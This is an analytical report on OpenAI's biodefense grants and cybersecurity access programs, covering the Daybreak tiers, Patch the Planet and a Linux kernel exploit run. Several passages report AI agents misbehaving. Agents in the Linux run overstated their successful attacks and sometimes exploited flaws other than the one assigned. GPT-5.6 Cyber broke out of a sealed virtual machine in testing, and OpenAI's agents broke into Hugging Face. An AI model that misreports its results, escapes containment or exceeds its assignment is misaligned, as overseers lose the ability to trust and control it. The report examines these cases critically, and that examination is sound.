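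The OpenAI Foundation funded work on early detection. The Foundation owns about a quarter of the company and has nearly the same board, but it makes its own grants. SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* describes how the organization will spend $17.2 million from the Foundation. SecureBio collects wastewater and nasal swabs and reads all the genetic material in them, a method called metagenomic sequencing. This method doesn't require deciding in advance what to look for, whereas an ordinary test looks for a particular virus and could miss one engineered to match nothing on the usual lists.

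It takes SecureBio about fourteen days to get from a sample to a result that someone can act on. It aims to cut that to three within a year, extend nasal swabbing to three more cities, and raise its weekly output to 80 billion pairs of readings. The time saved could matter a great deal. If infections in a new outbreak doubled every four days, then over the eleven days saved they would grow by a factor of

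$$2^{11/4} \approx 6.7$$

so a warning on the faster schedule would come when there were about a seventh as many cases. This assumes that the outbreak is already visible in the samples and that officials act on the warning.

Most of the improvement would come from better transport, automation and data processing rather than new science. SecureBio's laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but lacks the money for supplies to run at that rate. The targets are specific enough for outsiders to check. SecureBio adds that a system to protect a whole country would cost far more.

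The grant creates a potential conflict of interest, because another team at SecureBio tests OpenAI's models before release. SecureBio says that the testing team has separate leadership and budgets, that the grant can pay only for detection, and that the grant doesn't limit what anyone at SecureBio publishes. SecureBio's unfavorable finding about GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards, published the same year, is somewhat reassuring. Such pressure is usually subtle, though, and the hope of another grant could influence SecureBio more than the terms of this one.

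### Investments, grants and credits

OpenAI and its Foundation have supported biodefense in several forms, which differ in what the giver might get back.

| Recipient | Giver | Form | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red Queen Bio | OpenAI | Investment | Part of a $15 million round |
| Valthos | OpenAI | Investment | Probably part of a $30 million round |
| SecureBio's detection work | OpenAI Foundation | Grant | $17.2 million |
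| NTI | OpenAI | Cash and API credits | A share of $1 million in cash and up to $1 million in credits |
| UK AI Biosecurity Lab | OpenAI | Computing, credits and model access | £100 million |

#### Stakes in two start-ups

OpenAI led Red Queen Bio's first major funding round on 13 November 2025, according to *OpenAI's Strategic Investments in Biodefense* (Miller, 2026). *OpenAI leads $15M investment in AI biosecurity startup* (Code Mastery Centre, 2025) reports that Red Queen's founders had already worked with OpenAI and noticed how inventive its models were in biology. They planned to identify threats AI might make possible and develop countermeasures before anyone needed them. The Miami Herald attributes all of a $30 million round in Valthos, another biodefense start-up, to OpenAI. Rounds of that size usually have several investors, so OpenAI probably provided only part of the money. Its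 share of either round is unclear.

As an investor, OpenAI profits if Red Queen or Valthos succeeds. It was open about this motive in June 2025, when it predicted that safety and security would "pencil out for investors". OpenAI had already invested in Red Queen when it published its December 2025 report on GPT-5 as a designer of experiments, a favorable result about its own model that Red Queen had helped produce. The result may well be right, but it would be more convincing if an unconnected laboratory repeated it.

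Investment also suits some kinds of biodefense better than others. A company that sells screening software to DNA manufacturers already has customers, while a drug against a virus that doesn't exist yet has almost no buyers, except perhaps a government that wants a stockpile. If OpenAI relies on investors to pay for defenses, the least profitable ones will still need grants or public money.

#### The grant to NTI

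In August 2026, OpenAI (the company, not its Foundation) chose NTI as one of 14 recipients from more than 400 people and organizations that answered a call for proposals. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) says that NTI will examine whether the law allows people in different countries to share information about AI models' biological capabilities, the risks, and ways to reduce them, and will then design a basic system for sharing it.

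Hayley Severance of NTI said in Scientific American's *OpenAI funds research to try to stop AI from being used* that the problem exists between laboratories as well as countries. If one AI company discovers a way around its biological safeguards, for example, the same trick might work on a competitor's model. Antitrust law may be one obstacle to warning the competitor, since it restricts cooperation between rivals. The Council on Strategic Risks, which received one of the other 13 grants, has already recommended changes to US antitrust policy so that AI companies can work together on biological risks.

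OpenAI didn't publish NTI's share of the money. An equal split would give each project about $71,000 in cash and up to the same amount in credits. Scientific American reported that each recipient could get up to $1 million in credits, but OpenAI and *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* (Chalfant, 2026) both give that figure as the total for all recipients. NTI plans to use its credits to label information so that it can analyze more of it.

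NTI proposed biosecurity work under a general policy program, and OpenAI accepted it. The call for proposals was about AI's effects on the economy and society, and nine of the 14 projects deal with subjects such as taxes, jobs, energy and hospitals, so OpenAI's biological risk category doesn't seem to be the reason for the funding.

#### The British laboratory

The largest commitment came on 24 October 2026, when the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) announced a new research organization with "up to £300mn" in support. Of this, £100 million is public money. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing, credits and access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. The Cabinet Office says OpenAI's contribution will come through Rosalind Biodefense, so the donor is the company, not the Foundation.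 Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will join the research and offer their tools.

The laboratory will be an independent nonprofit, working first on detecting new threats early and developing vaccines and treatments faster. The government's wider biosecurity initiative is worth £165 million, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports a separate 65 million for developing countermeasures.

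Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share was not cash, and that the government had not named a director, site or start date, or said over how many years it would spend its £100 million. The timescale matters because £100 million over ten years would pay for a much smaller organization than the same sum over three.

The mix of support is also odd. For every pound of public money, the laboratory could have up to two pounds of AI credits at face value, but it can't use credits to pay a technician or buy a sequencing machine. OpenAI itself says in its action plan that "biology is physical" and that progress depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing. The government also hopes to attract charitable donations, which would help more as cash.

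### From measuring misuse to equipping defenders

OpenAI's early outside work in biology mostly measured how much its models could help an attacker. By 2026 the company was putting much more effort into helping defenders. Measurement continued, for example in the tests on Astra, but only one of the action plan's five parts covers measuring risk and benefit.

OpenAI's main argument for this change is that its safeguards don't cover other developers' models, so it wants trusted partners to build defenses before less responsible people have similar tools. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million* quotes Altman making a similar point, that "no company can sufficiently mitigate these on their own". RAND researchers also argue, according to the Hindustan Times, that no single safeguard can stop people from using AI to develop weapons. They recommend restricting access, screening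 ingredients, detecting misuse, and planning for deterrence and response.

Better defenses would be useful even if fears about AI turned out to be exaggerated, because a faster vaccine or an earlier warning protects people from natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents as well as attacks. A better safeguard on a chatbot does not have this benefit if nobody would have used the chatbot to make a weapon.

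In the tests of ChatGPT agent, the outside experts expected it to help people with laboratory experience more than beginners. If they were right, that is another reason to think AI companies could do a lot of good by giving their best models to professionals who work on vaccines and detection.

But that is also a reason to worry, because a skilled attacker would benefit too. A model that predicts which mutations let a virus escape a vaccine could help someone design a better vaccine or a more dangerous virus. Severance told Scientific American that she worried about sophisticated people in well-equipped laboratories being able to do "even more". Such people would have credentials much like those of the people Rosalind Biodefense admits.

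Vetting reduces this danger but can't remove it. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory sent the anthrax letters of 2001, although other scientists questioned the evidence. He would have passed any check on his institution. Criminals could also steal an honest researcher's account. And the overall risk rises with the number of users, even if each one is very safe. If q is the chance that a given institution's access leads to misuse in a year, and N is the number of institutions, the chance of at least one case is

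$$P = 1-(1-q)^N$$

assuming that the institutions' risks are independent. Suppose q is one in a thousand, a number invented for illustration. With 50 institutions, the chance of at least one case in a year is about 5%. With 1,000 it is about 63%. Most misuse would be minor and wouldn't produce a weapon, but the calculation shows why OpenAI can't judge the program's safety by looking at each applicant alone.

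OpenAI can limit the damage by monitoring API users and cutting them off, because they send their questions to its computers and don't have a copy of the model. For government partners, it plans to restrict access to authorized people and defined tasks, and to have experts review the scientific results.

The danger also varies greatly by project. Modeling how an epidemic spreads through a city, or checking DNA orders, requires little help that would be useful for making a weapon. The Johns Hopkins laboratory's plans are more sensitive because they include working out the properties of emerging biological threats. For work like this, the case for access depends on how well OpenAI vets and monitors users, and the company has published few details about either.

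Special access to GPT-Rosalind is most valuable when the model is much better than the alternatives, which is also when misuse would be most dangerous. If attackers will soon have similar models anyway, a leak would do little extra harm, but OpenAI's program would also do little extra good, because defenders would soon have similar models too. A head start for defenders could still be worth having if defenses take years to build, as vaccine factories and detection networks do.

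Support for defenders might also weaken the pressure on OpenAI to make its own models safe. The company could point to its biodefense work when people criticize a release, or its managers could worry less about releasing a dangerous model. That would be a mistake at the present scale, because a detection network that covers a few cities doesn't stop anyone from starting an outbreak, and doctors would still need a treatment even if a warning came three days after the first positive sample.

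OpenAI began this work with models it treated as High level, before its framework required it to help with pandemic preparedness. It may have been preparing early for models at the Critical level, because vaccines and warning systems take a long time to build. It also had commercial reasons to get national laboratories and governments using its models. The public record doesn't show which motive mattered more.

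### Results from sponsored projects

OpenAI reported no scientific results on the day it launched Rosalind Biodefense, which is unsurprising. Fourth Eon was "excited to test" the model, Lawrence Livermore was "examining" what AI tools could do, and the Johns Hopkins laboratory "intends" to use one. Neither the action plan nor the British government's announcement five months after the launch includes any results, though the announcement was meant to introduce a different project.

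To show that the program works, OpenAI would need results from the institutions with access, not just a list of them. Fourth Eon could test its software on a set of orders that includes disguised dangerous sequences, and compare how many it catches with and without GPT-Rosalind at the same number of false alarms. The Johns Hopkins laboratory could count how many enzymes it has to make, with and without the model, before it finds a useful one. Neither would have to publish the sequences. OpenAI has promised to share high-level findings where this creates no hazard, and results like these should qualify.

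CEPI may be able to report sooner than most, because it was responding to a real outbreak when it got access. It could say whether the model saved time on the Ebola vaccine work, though it would have to estimate how long the work would have taken without it. NTI's project was due to run for six months, with results in 2027, and SecureBio gave itself a year to reach its three-day target.

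## Operating figures from the cyber access programs of 2026

Until 2026, OpenAI's outside support for cybersecurity consisted mostly of small research grants, which produced papers and code. OpenAI then began giving defenders access to its models on a much larger scale. Most of the evidence since then consists of counts of approved organizations, vulnerabilities found and patches accepted, and most of those counts come from OpenAI or a company it funds.

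### The grant program after 5 February 2026

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, the first time it had done so for any model in that category. The same day, OpenAI committed $10 million in API credits through its Cybersecurity Grant Program, ten times the original fund (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026). It wanted to give the credits to teams that had already shown they could find and fix flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

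OpenAI also changed the program's stated purpose. Grantable's *OpenAI Cybersecurity Grant Program*, a listing for grant seekers, reproduces a notice that the program would now "focus on large-scale deployment of our models to accelerate cyber defense". Studying how well models can attack systems was one of the program's original aims, but it doesn't obviously fit that description. The preference for applicants with a track record also favors established security companies over a graduate student with a new idea.

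OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names as first recipients Socket and Semgrep, which help companies avoid compromised software components, and Calif and Trail of Bits, which look for vulnerabilities. All four are companies, whereas five of the eight grantees OpenAI described in 2024 were at universities. The program's 2023 terms prohibit grantees from selling or transferring credits.

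### How a defender gets access

GPT-5.3-Codex came with monitors that look for suspicious cyber activity. These can also block legitimate work, because a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from the code's owner or from an attacker. In response, OpenAI created Trusted Access for Cyber, which relaxes the safeguards for people whose identity it has checked. The program is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's line of cybersecurity products.

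By November 2026, according to OpenAI, an individual applicant, who must be at least 18, had to:

1. Have an eligible paid plan.
2. Turn on extra account security, with at least two secure sign-in methods, one of them a physical security key. This disables passwords and codes sent by email or text, so someone who loses both the keys and the recovery codes may lose the account for good.
3. Prove their identity. In April, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) described this step as sending a photo of a government ID to Persona, an identity-checking company.
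4. Choose a physical key to use for Daybreak, then check whether OpenAI has approved them. Completing the steps doesn't guarantee approval.

According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organization starts by filling out a form. Persona then verifies the business, and OpenAI reviews the organization's eligibility and decides which tier it may use. After approval, an administrator must still turn on access for particular people or projects. Governments apply separately.

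| Tier | Who can get it | What it unlocks | Typical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Anyone | General models with ordinary safeguards | Writing, reviewing and patching code |
| Daybreak Blue | Approved individuals and organizations | Fewer refusals on older general models and on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Sorting vulnerabilities, analyzing malware, responding to intrusions |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organizations | Fewer refusals on newer general models too, including Astra, and access to the specialized GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval. | Penetration testing, red teaming, vulnerability research |

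OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example of how the access tiers differed in May, before they had their present names. OpenAI asked for a working attack on a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary GPT-5.5 refused. GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote the attack and tested it locally, but refused to use it on a live website. The specialized GPT-5.5-Cyber prepared an attack on the live site and demonstrated it by taking over a test server.

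Whether that last step is legitimate depends on who owns the website, which the model can't easily find out. OpenAI therefore relies heavily on vetting the user, and has acknowledged that it would need to be more confident about which systems people were targeting before it could widen access.

OpenAI prohibits some uses in every tier. Users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. In May OpenAI said its safeguards still blocked requests to steal credentials, deploy malware or exploit other people's systems. Customers can't resell their access or build it into a product for others, except through a separate partner program.

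In April, OpenAI set out to use "clear, objective criteria" so that it wouldn't have to decide arbitrarily who got access. The identity check is fairly objective, but OpenAI also weighs an applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly, which is a matter of judgment.

### From a specialized model to $1 billion

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (14 April 2026). The model refused fewer security requests and could analyze a compiled program without its source code. OpenAI planned to expand trusted access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. The company argued that it was neither practical nor appropriate to "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Anthropic, a competitor, was giving its Mythos Preview model to only about 40 organizations, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified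 users* (2026).

Willison pointed out that people who wanted the best model still had to fill in a further application, which felt to him similar to Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access program. The main difference was that OpenAI had opened its lower tier to many more people. That tier has since come to cover less of what OpenAI sells. An individual can get Blue but can't apply for Red, and by the end of November Blue on its own no longer relaxed the safeguards on Astra or on OpenAI's newest general models.

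OpenAI launched Daybreak in May in response to Glasswing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs*. Competition thus explains at least part of the program's rapid growth. The first version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, also released in May, was more permissive than GPT-5.5 but not meant to be much more capable. OpenAI announced the full version on 22 June in *Daybreak* (2026). By OpenAI's own measurements, it turned 39.5% of the known vulnerabilities in one test into working attacks, compared with 26% for GPT-5.5.

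OpenAI started two other efforts the same day. Its partner program lets security companies use the models in their own products and services, without giving their customers direct access. Patch the Planet pays security engineers, mainly from Trail of Bits, to find and fix flaws in open-source software alongside the people who maintain it.

In August, TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported the split into Blue and Red tiers and a new model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. In *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), OpenAI opened both tiers to partners, including the consultancies Accenture and PwC and the security companies CrowdStrike and Cloudflare.

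OpenAI classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September, seven months after it first treated a model as High. Two days later, in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it committed $1 billion to subsidized model access, training and technical support, beginning in the United States. OpenAI gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It wants recipients to use the full amount within six months, by early March 2027. Its previous offer of this kind was up to $1 million in credits and other help for water systems that had suffered attacks.

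The program has kept growing since October. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a limited number of Red customers on 5 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reports from CyberScoop and TechCrunch. The model's training included a simulation based on the summer's Hugging Face break-in, meant to keep it within the limits of an assignment. A week later, Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s Daybreak brings AI agents to security testing and vulnerability fixes* (2026) described two new products, one that attacks a customer's web applications to find flaws and one that prepares patches.

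### What the figures count

OpenAI reported that the program had "2,000 approved organizations and workspaces" in September. One company can have several workspaces, so the number of organizations may be lower, and approval doesn't show that anyone used the model. OpenAI also mentioned a meeting of utilities that collectively serve more than half the US population. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* noted that this figure describes attendance at the meeting.

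Usage figures are a little more informative. NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) in a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. That is heavy use, but it doesn't show how much useful work was done, because an agent that repeats the same steps without making progress also uses a lot of tokens.

Codex Security, a tool that scans code and suggests fixes, had covered more than 30,000 codebases by June. People had marked over 70,000 of its findings as fixed, and software had automatically judged more than 500,000 to be fixed. OpenAI used the larger number in its publicity graphic, but the smaller one is better evidence because software can also count a finding as fixed when a developer deletes or rewrites the code for another reason. Neither figure shows how severe the flaws were. In April, OpenAI had counted only serious flaws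 and said the tool had contributed to just over 3,000 fixes.

#### Patch the Planet

Patch the Planet has the most useful records, because they follow a flaw from discovery to an accepted patch.

| | First week, June | Early October | Early November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted by | Trail of Bits | OpenAI | Trail of Bits |
| Projects | 19 | 41 | 72 |
| Issues | 51 (public only) | 858 | 2,055 |
| Patches written | 64 (public only) | 263 | 679 |
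| Patches accepted | 37 | 143 | 472 |

The June figures come from Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) and leave out flaws that the engineers had reported privately, so they aren't comparable with the later ones. The October figures are from the program's main web page, OpenAI's *Daybreak*, and the November ones are from Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*. The October figures may already have been out of date when OpenAI's page showed them, which would exaggerate the growth from October to November.

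The share of issues with an accepted patch rose from 17% to 23%. But the number without even a draft patch rose from 595 to 1,376, because the engineers, with the models' help, were finding issues much faster than they could fix them.

The 472 accepted patches do not equal 472 fixed vulnerabilities, because not every patch closes a security hole. In the first week, Trail of Bits also contributed tests, new features and ordinary repairs, and thought its best contributions might not be bug fixes. This other work could still be good for the projects.

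#### The Linux run

In mid-October, OpenAI's own cyber team used AI agents to find and exploit vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs Android phones and most cloud servers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that the first agents selected the 7% of the code that an ordinary user could reach and that mattered for security. Other agents found 2,308 possible bugs in that code within 12 hours, and a third group reproduced 1,724 of them. From the most promising bugs, agents built 1,169 attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Many shared a flaw with another attack, so OpenAI counted 948 separate vulnerabilities.

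When the ten-day project ended, Linux maintainers had accepted patches for 61 of these security issues, or 6%. Another 43 had patches in preparation, and 299 were under public discussion. The Vanguard USA, however, citing CyberScoop, reported that the owners had patched everything. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues* (Fadilpašić, 2026) is true as a headline only if "patched" means that the model wrote a patch.

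The agents' reports were unreliable. In an early run, they claimed 200 successful attacks, but reviewers found that 20 of these had exploited an unknown flaw other than the one assigned. OpenAI then added an independent check.

#### Confirmation from outside

The best evidence comes from people who own the software at risk or whose job is to protect it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, used models from several companies, including OpenAI, to review 27 software projects. Maintainers had assessed 88 of the potential issues found and confirmed 95% of those 88. Very few were false alarms, but people had probably removed weak findings before the maintainers saw them, and the result doesn't separate OpenAI's models from the others.

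CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in the software of MikroTik, a maker of network equipment. MikroTik released fixes, and CERT Polska confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already observed. This is much stronger evidence that the models protected someone than the figure of 500,000, though six is a far smaller number. OpenAI is the source for both accounts, but the agencies did the work and could contradict it.

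Most of the available feedback from maintainers comes from comments that Trail of Bits selected and published, and these are glowing. One maintainer reported nine new vulnerabilities in four days, in a project that had already had a security audit and a stream of AI-generated reports. Another said all the findings were correct and the patches needed only minor changes. But a third warned that it would "take us a while to get through them all".

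### What $1 billion in credits costs

Credits are worth their face value only to someone who would have bought that much at list price. For OpenAI, the direct cost is what it spends on running the models:

$$C = m \times u \times V$$

where V is the face value of the credits, u is the share that recipients use, and m is the cost of serving the models as a fraction of list price. If recipients used all of the $1 billion, the cost would be m times $1 billion. OpenAI doesn't publish m for these models.

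The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose serving the models costs OpenAI 30% of list price and recipients use 60% of $1 billion in credits. They receive $600 million of service at list price, which costs OpenAI $180 million to provide. If they would have bought a fifth of that service anyway, for $120 million, OpenAI also gives up its 70% margin on those sales, or $84 million in profit. The total cost is $264 million.

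The real figure could be higher or lower. Each dollar of credits could cost OpenAI very little if it has spare computing capacity, but nearly a dollar if it is short of chips and has to turn away paying customers to serve utilities. The commitment also covers training and technical support, which require staff and cost closer to their face value. OpenAI calls the access "subsidized", which may mean some recipients will pay part of the price.

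Even at an m of only 5%, the cost would be $50 million if recipients used everything. By comparison, OpenAI's nonprofit gave away $7.6 million in 22 grants in 2024, according to the tax data that Grantable quotes. At an m of 10%, February's $10 million would cost only $1 million, no more than the original grant fund would have cost if OpenAI had paid it all in cash.

The credits' value to defenders is harder to estimate. The Linux run used $1.2 million in credits, about $1,280 per vulnerability. Cybernews' *OpenAI’s agent uncovers 1K Linux kernel flaws, saving millions of dollars* reports that OpenAI compared this with hacking contests, which have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a similar attack on Linux. At those prices, 948 such attacks would earn between $19 million and $66 million. But contests paid that much because such attacks were scarce, and nobody would pay the same for the nine-hundredth.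 The $1.2 million also excludes the reviewers' salaries.

Small organizations may not be able to use $1 billion of model access in six months. That would be about $5.5 million a day, or roughly 45 projects the size of the Linux run running at all times. A town's water department doesn't have 40 million lines of code to scan, and may not have anyone free to read the results. If most of the commitment goes to model access, large open-source projects and security companies working for smaller organizations will probably have to use much of it. A consumption target also rewards OpenAI's staff for getting credits spent, which is easier than getting systems fixed.

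### Would research grants have done more?

The main argument for access is speed. The papers from the first grants took months or years, and others still had to apply their ideas. In Patch the Planet's first week, Trail of Bits privately reported a group of problems in aiohttp, a Python networking library, and its maintainers wrote and merged eight fixes within hours. Anyone who installs the updated library is a little safer.

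Only OpenAI can relax the safeguards on its own models, so a dollar's worth of access probably makes more difference than a dollar added to a research project that has other funders. Attackers may also soon have similar tools, in which case a patch this month could be worth more than a better method in three years.

Patch the Planet is somewhat misleading evidence for credits, though, because it provides skilled people as well as models. Trail of Bits assigned its whole security research organization to the first round. Its engineers concluded that finding bugs was now easy, and that the harder work was confirming them, judging their severity and writing patches that maintainers would accept. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) also reports that the models produce many false positives and that human review was essential. A water utility that receives only credits gets more help with finding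 bugs, which is already the easier part. Money for an engineer, or an engineer on loan, would probably be more useful, and OpenAI seems to have recognized this by including training in its September offer. OpenAI is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, a group through which state and local governments share information about cyber threats, but hasn't said how many organizations will take part.

#### Customers and dependence

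Free access is also a good way to find customers. Maintainers in Patch the Planet get six months of ChatGPT Pro and may want to keep it afterward. Individuals need a paid plan before they can apply for Blue. The partner program's announcement ends with an invitation to contact the sales team. The security work can still be valuable, and a company that profits from a program is more likely to continue it. But rapid growth in users is weak evidence of public benefit, because OpenAI would want that growth anyway.

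The commercial motive would matter most when the subsidy ends. A small utility that has rebuilt its security procedures around Daybreak would then have to pay, find another supplier or go back to its old methods. OpenAI could reduce this concern by publishing what recipients will pay after six months. OpenAI's application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, states that applying does not guarantee funding or access.

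Defenders also depend on OpenAI's decisions about models and eligibility. OpenAI will remove the API version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 1 February 2027, less than nine months after the first preview. Existing individual users had to add a physical security key by 1 October or lose access. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, one person reported losing approved access through what support staff called a technical fault, reapplying as instructed, and then being told they might be ineligible. This single complaint is unverified, but a security team could not easily plan around the risk of losing access during an attack.

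The test suites and bug-finding tools that Trail of Bits leaves behind belong to the projects and will mostly run without OpenAI's models. Credits spent building these tools are therefore less likely to create dependence on those models than credits spent on continuous scanning.

Some security researchers say the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download open models and strip out the safeguards, according to TechCrunch, as relayed by The Vanguard USA. This is a real drawback of vetting, but the more permissive models are dangerous enough to justify some vetting. Trail of Bits asked GPT-5.6 Cyber to break out of a virtual machine, the kind of sealed environment in which companies run such agents, and it got out three times. The third time, it found three previously unknown flaws by itself and combined them into a working attack.

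#### Too many reports

Open-source maintainers were already struggling with AI-generated reports before Patch the Planet began. Techzine described them as inundated with mostly useless fixes. In 94% of the widely used projects that the Linux Foundation and Harvard studied, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year. SiliconANGLE (2026) argued that sending more reports to teams that small increases their backlog without improving security.

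OpenAI and Trail of Bits have an engineer check every Patch the Planet finding before a maintainer sees it. The engineer removes duplicates and corrects the severity, because models on their own rate everything as critical. Trail of Bits also found that false alarms fell greatly when a project clearly documented what it does and doesn't treat as a security problem. But these precautions apply only to projects in the program. Thousands of approved users can run similar models on any open-source code and send the maintainers unchecked results.

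Correct reports can also burden maintainers, who have to read each patch, check that it breaks nothing else and release a new version. Users then have to install it, and until they do, attackers can use what has been published about the flaw. When the Linux project ended, far more of its vulnerabilities were under public discussion than had accepted patches. OpenAI kept the attack techniques secret and, on the advice of the Linux developers, began with the most serious flaws. It expects that within a few years even weaker models may be able to build an attack from a disclosed vulnerability, which would leave maintainers less time to deal with each report.

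## What the outside work displaced and what it made possible

OpenAI started several outside programs at about the same time as it changed how it classified its models. If its risk categories guided its outside work, new programs should have followed such changes.

| OpenAI's statement about its models | Outside work announced near it | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June 2025: expects its next models to reach High in biology | The biodefense summit | Same day |
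| 17 July 2025: treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | A bounty for getting past its biology safeguards | Same day |
| 5 February 2026: treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity | Trusted access for defenders, and $10 million in API credits | Same day |
| 1 September 2026: places Astra at Critical in cybersecurity | $1 billion in subsidized access and support for defenders | Two days |

OpenAI chose all of these dates, so the matches are unlikely to be coincidences. But they may show only that OpenAI prefers to announce a danger and a remedy together. A new model could also explain both announcements, because a model that is good at hacking gets a higher rating and is more useful to defenders. OpenAI also widened its cyber access programs in April, May, June and November 2026, each time with a new or updated security model but no move to a new threshold. Model releases therefore predict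 the programs better than classifications do.

The amounts fit the categories a little better, since OpenAI offered a hundred times as much at Critical as at High. However, the larger offer came when OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*. OpenAI might have made a large offer that week however it had classified the model.

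The cybersecurity grants don't fit the pattern. They began in June 2023, six months before the first framework, and OpenAI's reasons for them didn't depend on a threshold. It cited an old complaint among defenders, that they must be right every time while an attacker has to be right only once, and hoped they could make up for this by working together. Running the grants could instead have helped persuade OpenAI to track cybersecurity.

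On 14 December 2023, OpenAI also launched $10 million in grants for alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, according to *Superalignment Fast Grants* (Aschenbrenner, 2023). The first framework came out four days later. The close dates are poor evidence that the two were parts of one plan, because the framework had no alignment category. Its nearest category, model autonomy, covered what a model could do without people, not whether it would try to do it.

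The framework's wording is better evidence than timing of whether it prompted the outside work. It requires OpenAI to help defenders at the High level in cybersecurity but only at the Critical level in biology. That requirement may explain some of the cyber work, but not the biodefense work. Rosalind Biodefense opened ten months after OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology, and OpenAI joined the British laboratory five months later. Neither step coincided with a new biology classification.

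### Risks without a comparable program

OpenAI listed persuasion as a tracked risk from December 2023 to April 2025, but there is little sign of an outside program on it in that period. A small program could have escaped notice, but the apparent gap suggests that tracking a risk was not enough to attract outside work. The closest match is one of the sixteen project ideas in the 2023 cybersecurity call, which OpenAI suggested before persuasion became a category. It concerned detecting social engineering, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up passwords or access.

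Removing persuasion from the framework probably didn't end much outside research on persuasion, because little existed. It may still have prevented some from starting, since a company has less reason to fund research on a danger it has decided doesn't belong in its safety framework.

OpenAI still tracks AI self-improvement as a risk category, and outside work near it has consisted of testing. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' intentions. That risk overlaps with self-improvement because such agents do some of the companies' research, but it is a different question from how much they speed up that research.

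Self-improvement has no equivalent of trusted access because there is no outside profession of defenders to support. Hospitals, vaccine makers and utilities already employ people to fight viruses and hackers, so OpenAI can give those people a better model. A model that sped up AI research would mostly do so inside an AI company, and giving more people access to it might make the problem worse. The kind of help outsiders can offer seems to matter at least as much as whether a risk is on the list.

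OpenAI also pays for work that no category covers. One of its 14 policy grants of August 2026 went to Yonsei University in South Korea, where researchers will use AI to analyze National Assembly records and assess how well the assembly oversees the government, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI partners with Yonsei University for advanced AI research* (2026).

#### The pooled AI Safety Fund

OpenAI contributes to the AI Safety Fund but doesn't control it, which makes the fund a useful comparison. The Frontier Model Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023 with more than $10 million. In late 2024 it invited proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents, and synthetic content, such as fake images and video. The following year it gave more than $5 million to 11 projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the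 Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

Judging by their titles, about seven of the 11 projects deal with biology or cybersecurity. At least three others are about overseeing AI agents, and none is clearly about synthetic content. So companies and donors that OpenAI's framework doesn't bind also focused on the same two dangers, which makes OpenAI's categories less likely to be the main cause of its focus. A view that much of the field already shared would explain both the categories and the grants.

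The fund also paid for studies of how much AI helps people with hacking, similar to the laboratory trials in biology. Such studies are scarce in OpenAI's cybersecurity program. Morgan State University is comparing how well people carry out cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. Nemesys Insights, a company, is running a "human uplift study", apparently on the industrial control systems that run factories and power plants. Uplift studies need paid participants as well as models, and the fund's average grant was at least $450,000, compared with perhaps $36,000 in OpenAI's program.

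The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. The Frontier Model Forum then took over. The fund is now less independent because the companies that support the Forum build the models that grantees test.

### Did this work take resources from alignment?

Alignment is the most likely victim of displacement, because it competes for the same safety researchers and donors. Displacement should leave at least one of these signs:

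- **Shared money.** OpenAI paid for biological or cyber work from a budget that would otherwise have gone to alignment.
- **Moved staff.** People stopped working on alignment in order to work on biological or cyber risk.
- **A closed program.** An alignment program ended as a biological or cyber program began, and the new one used what the old one had left behind.

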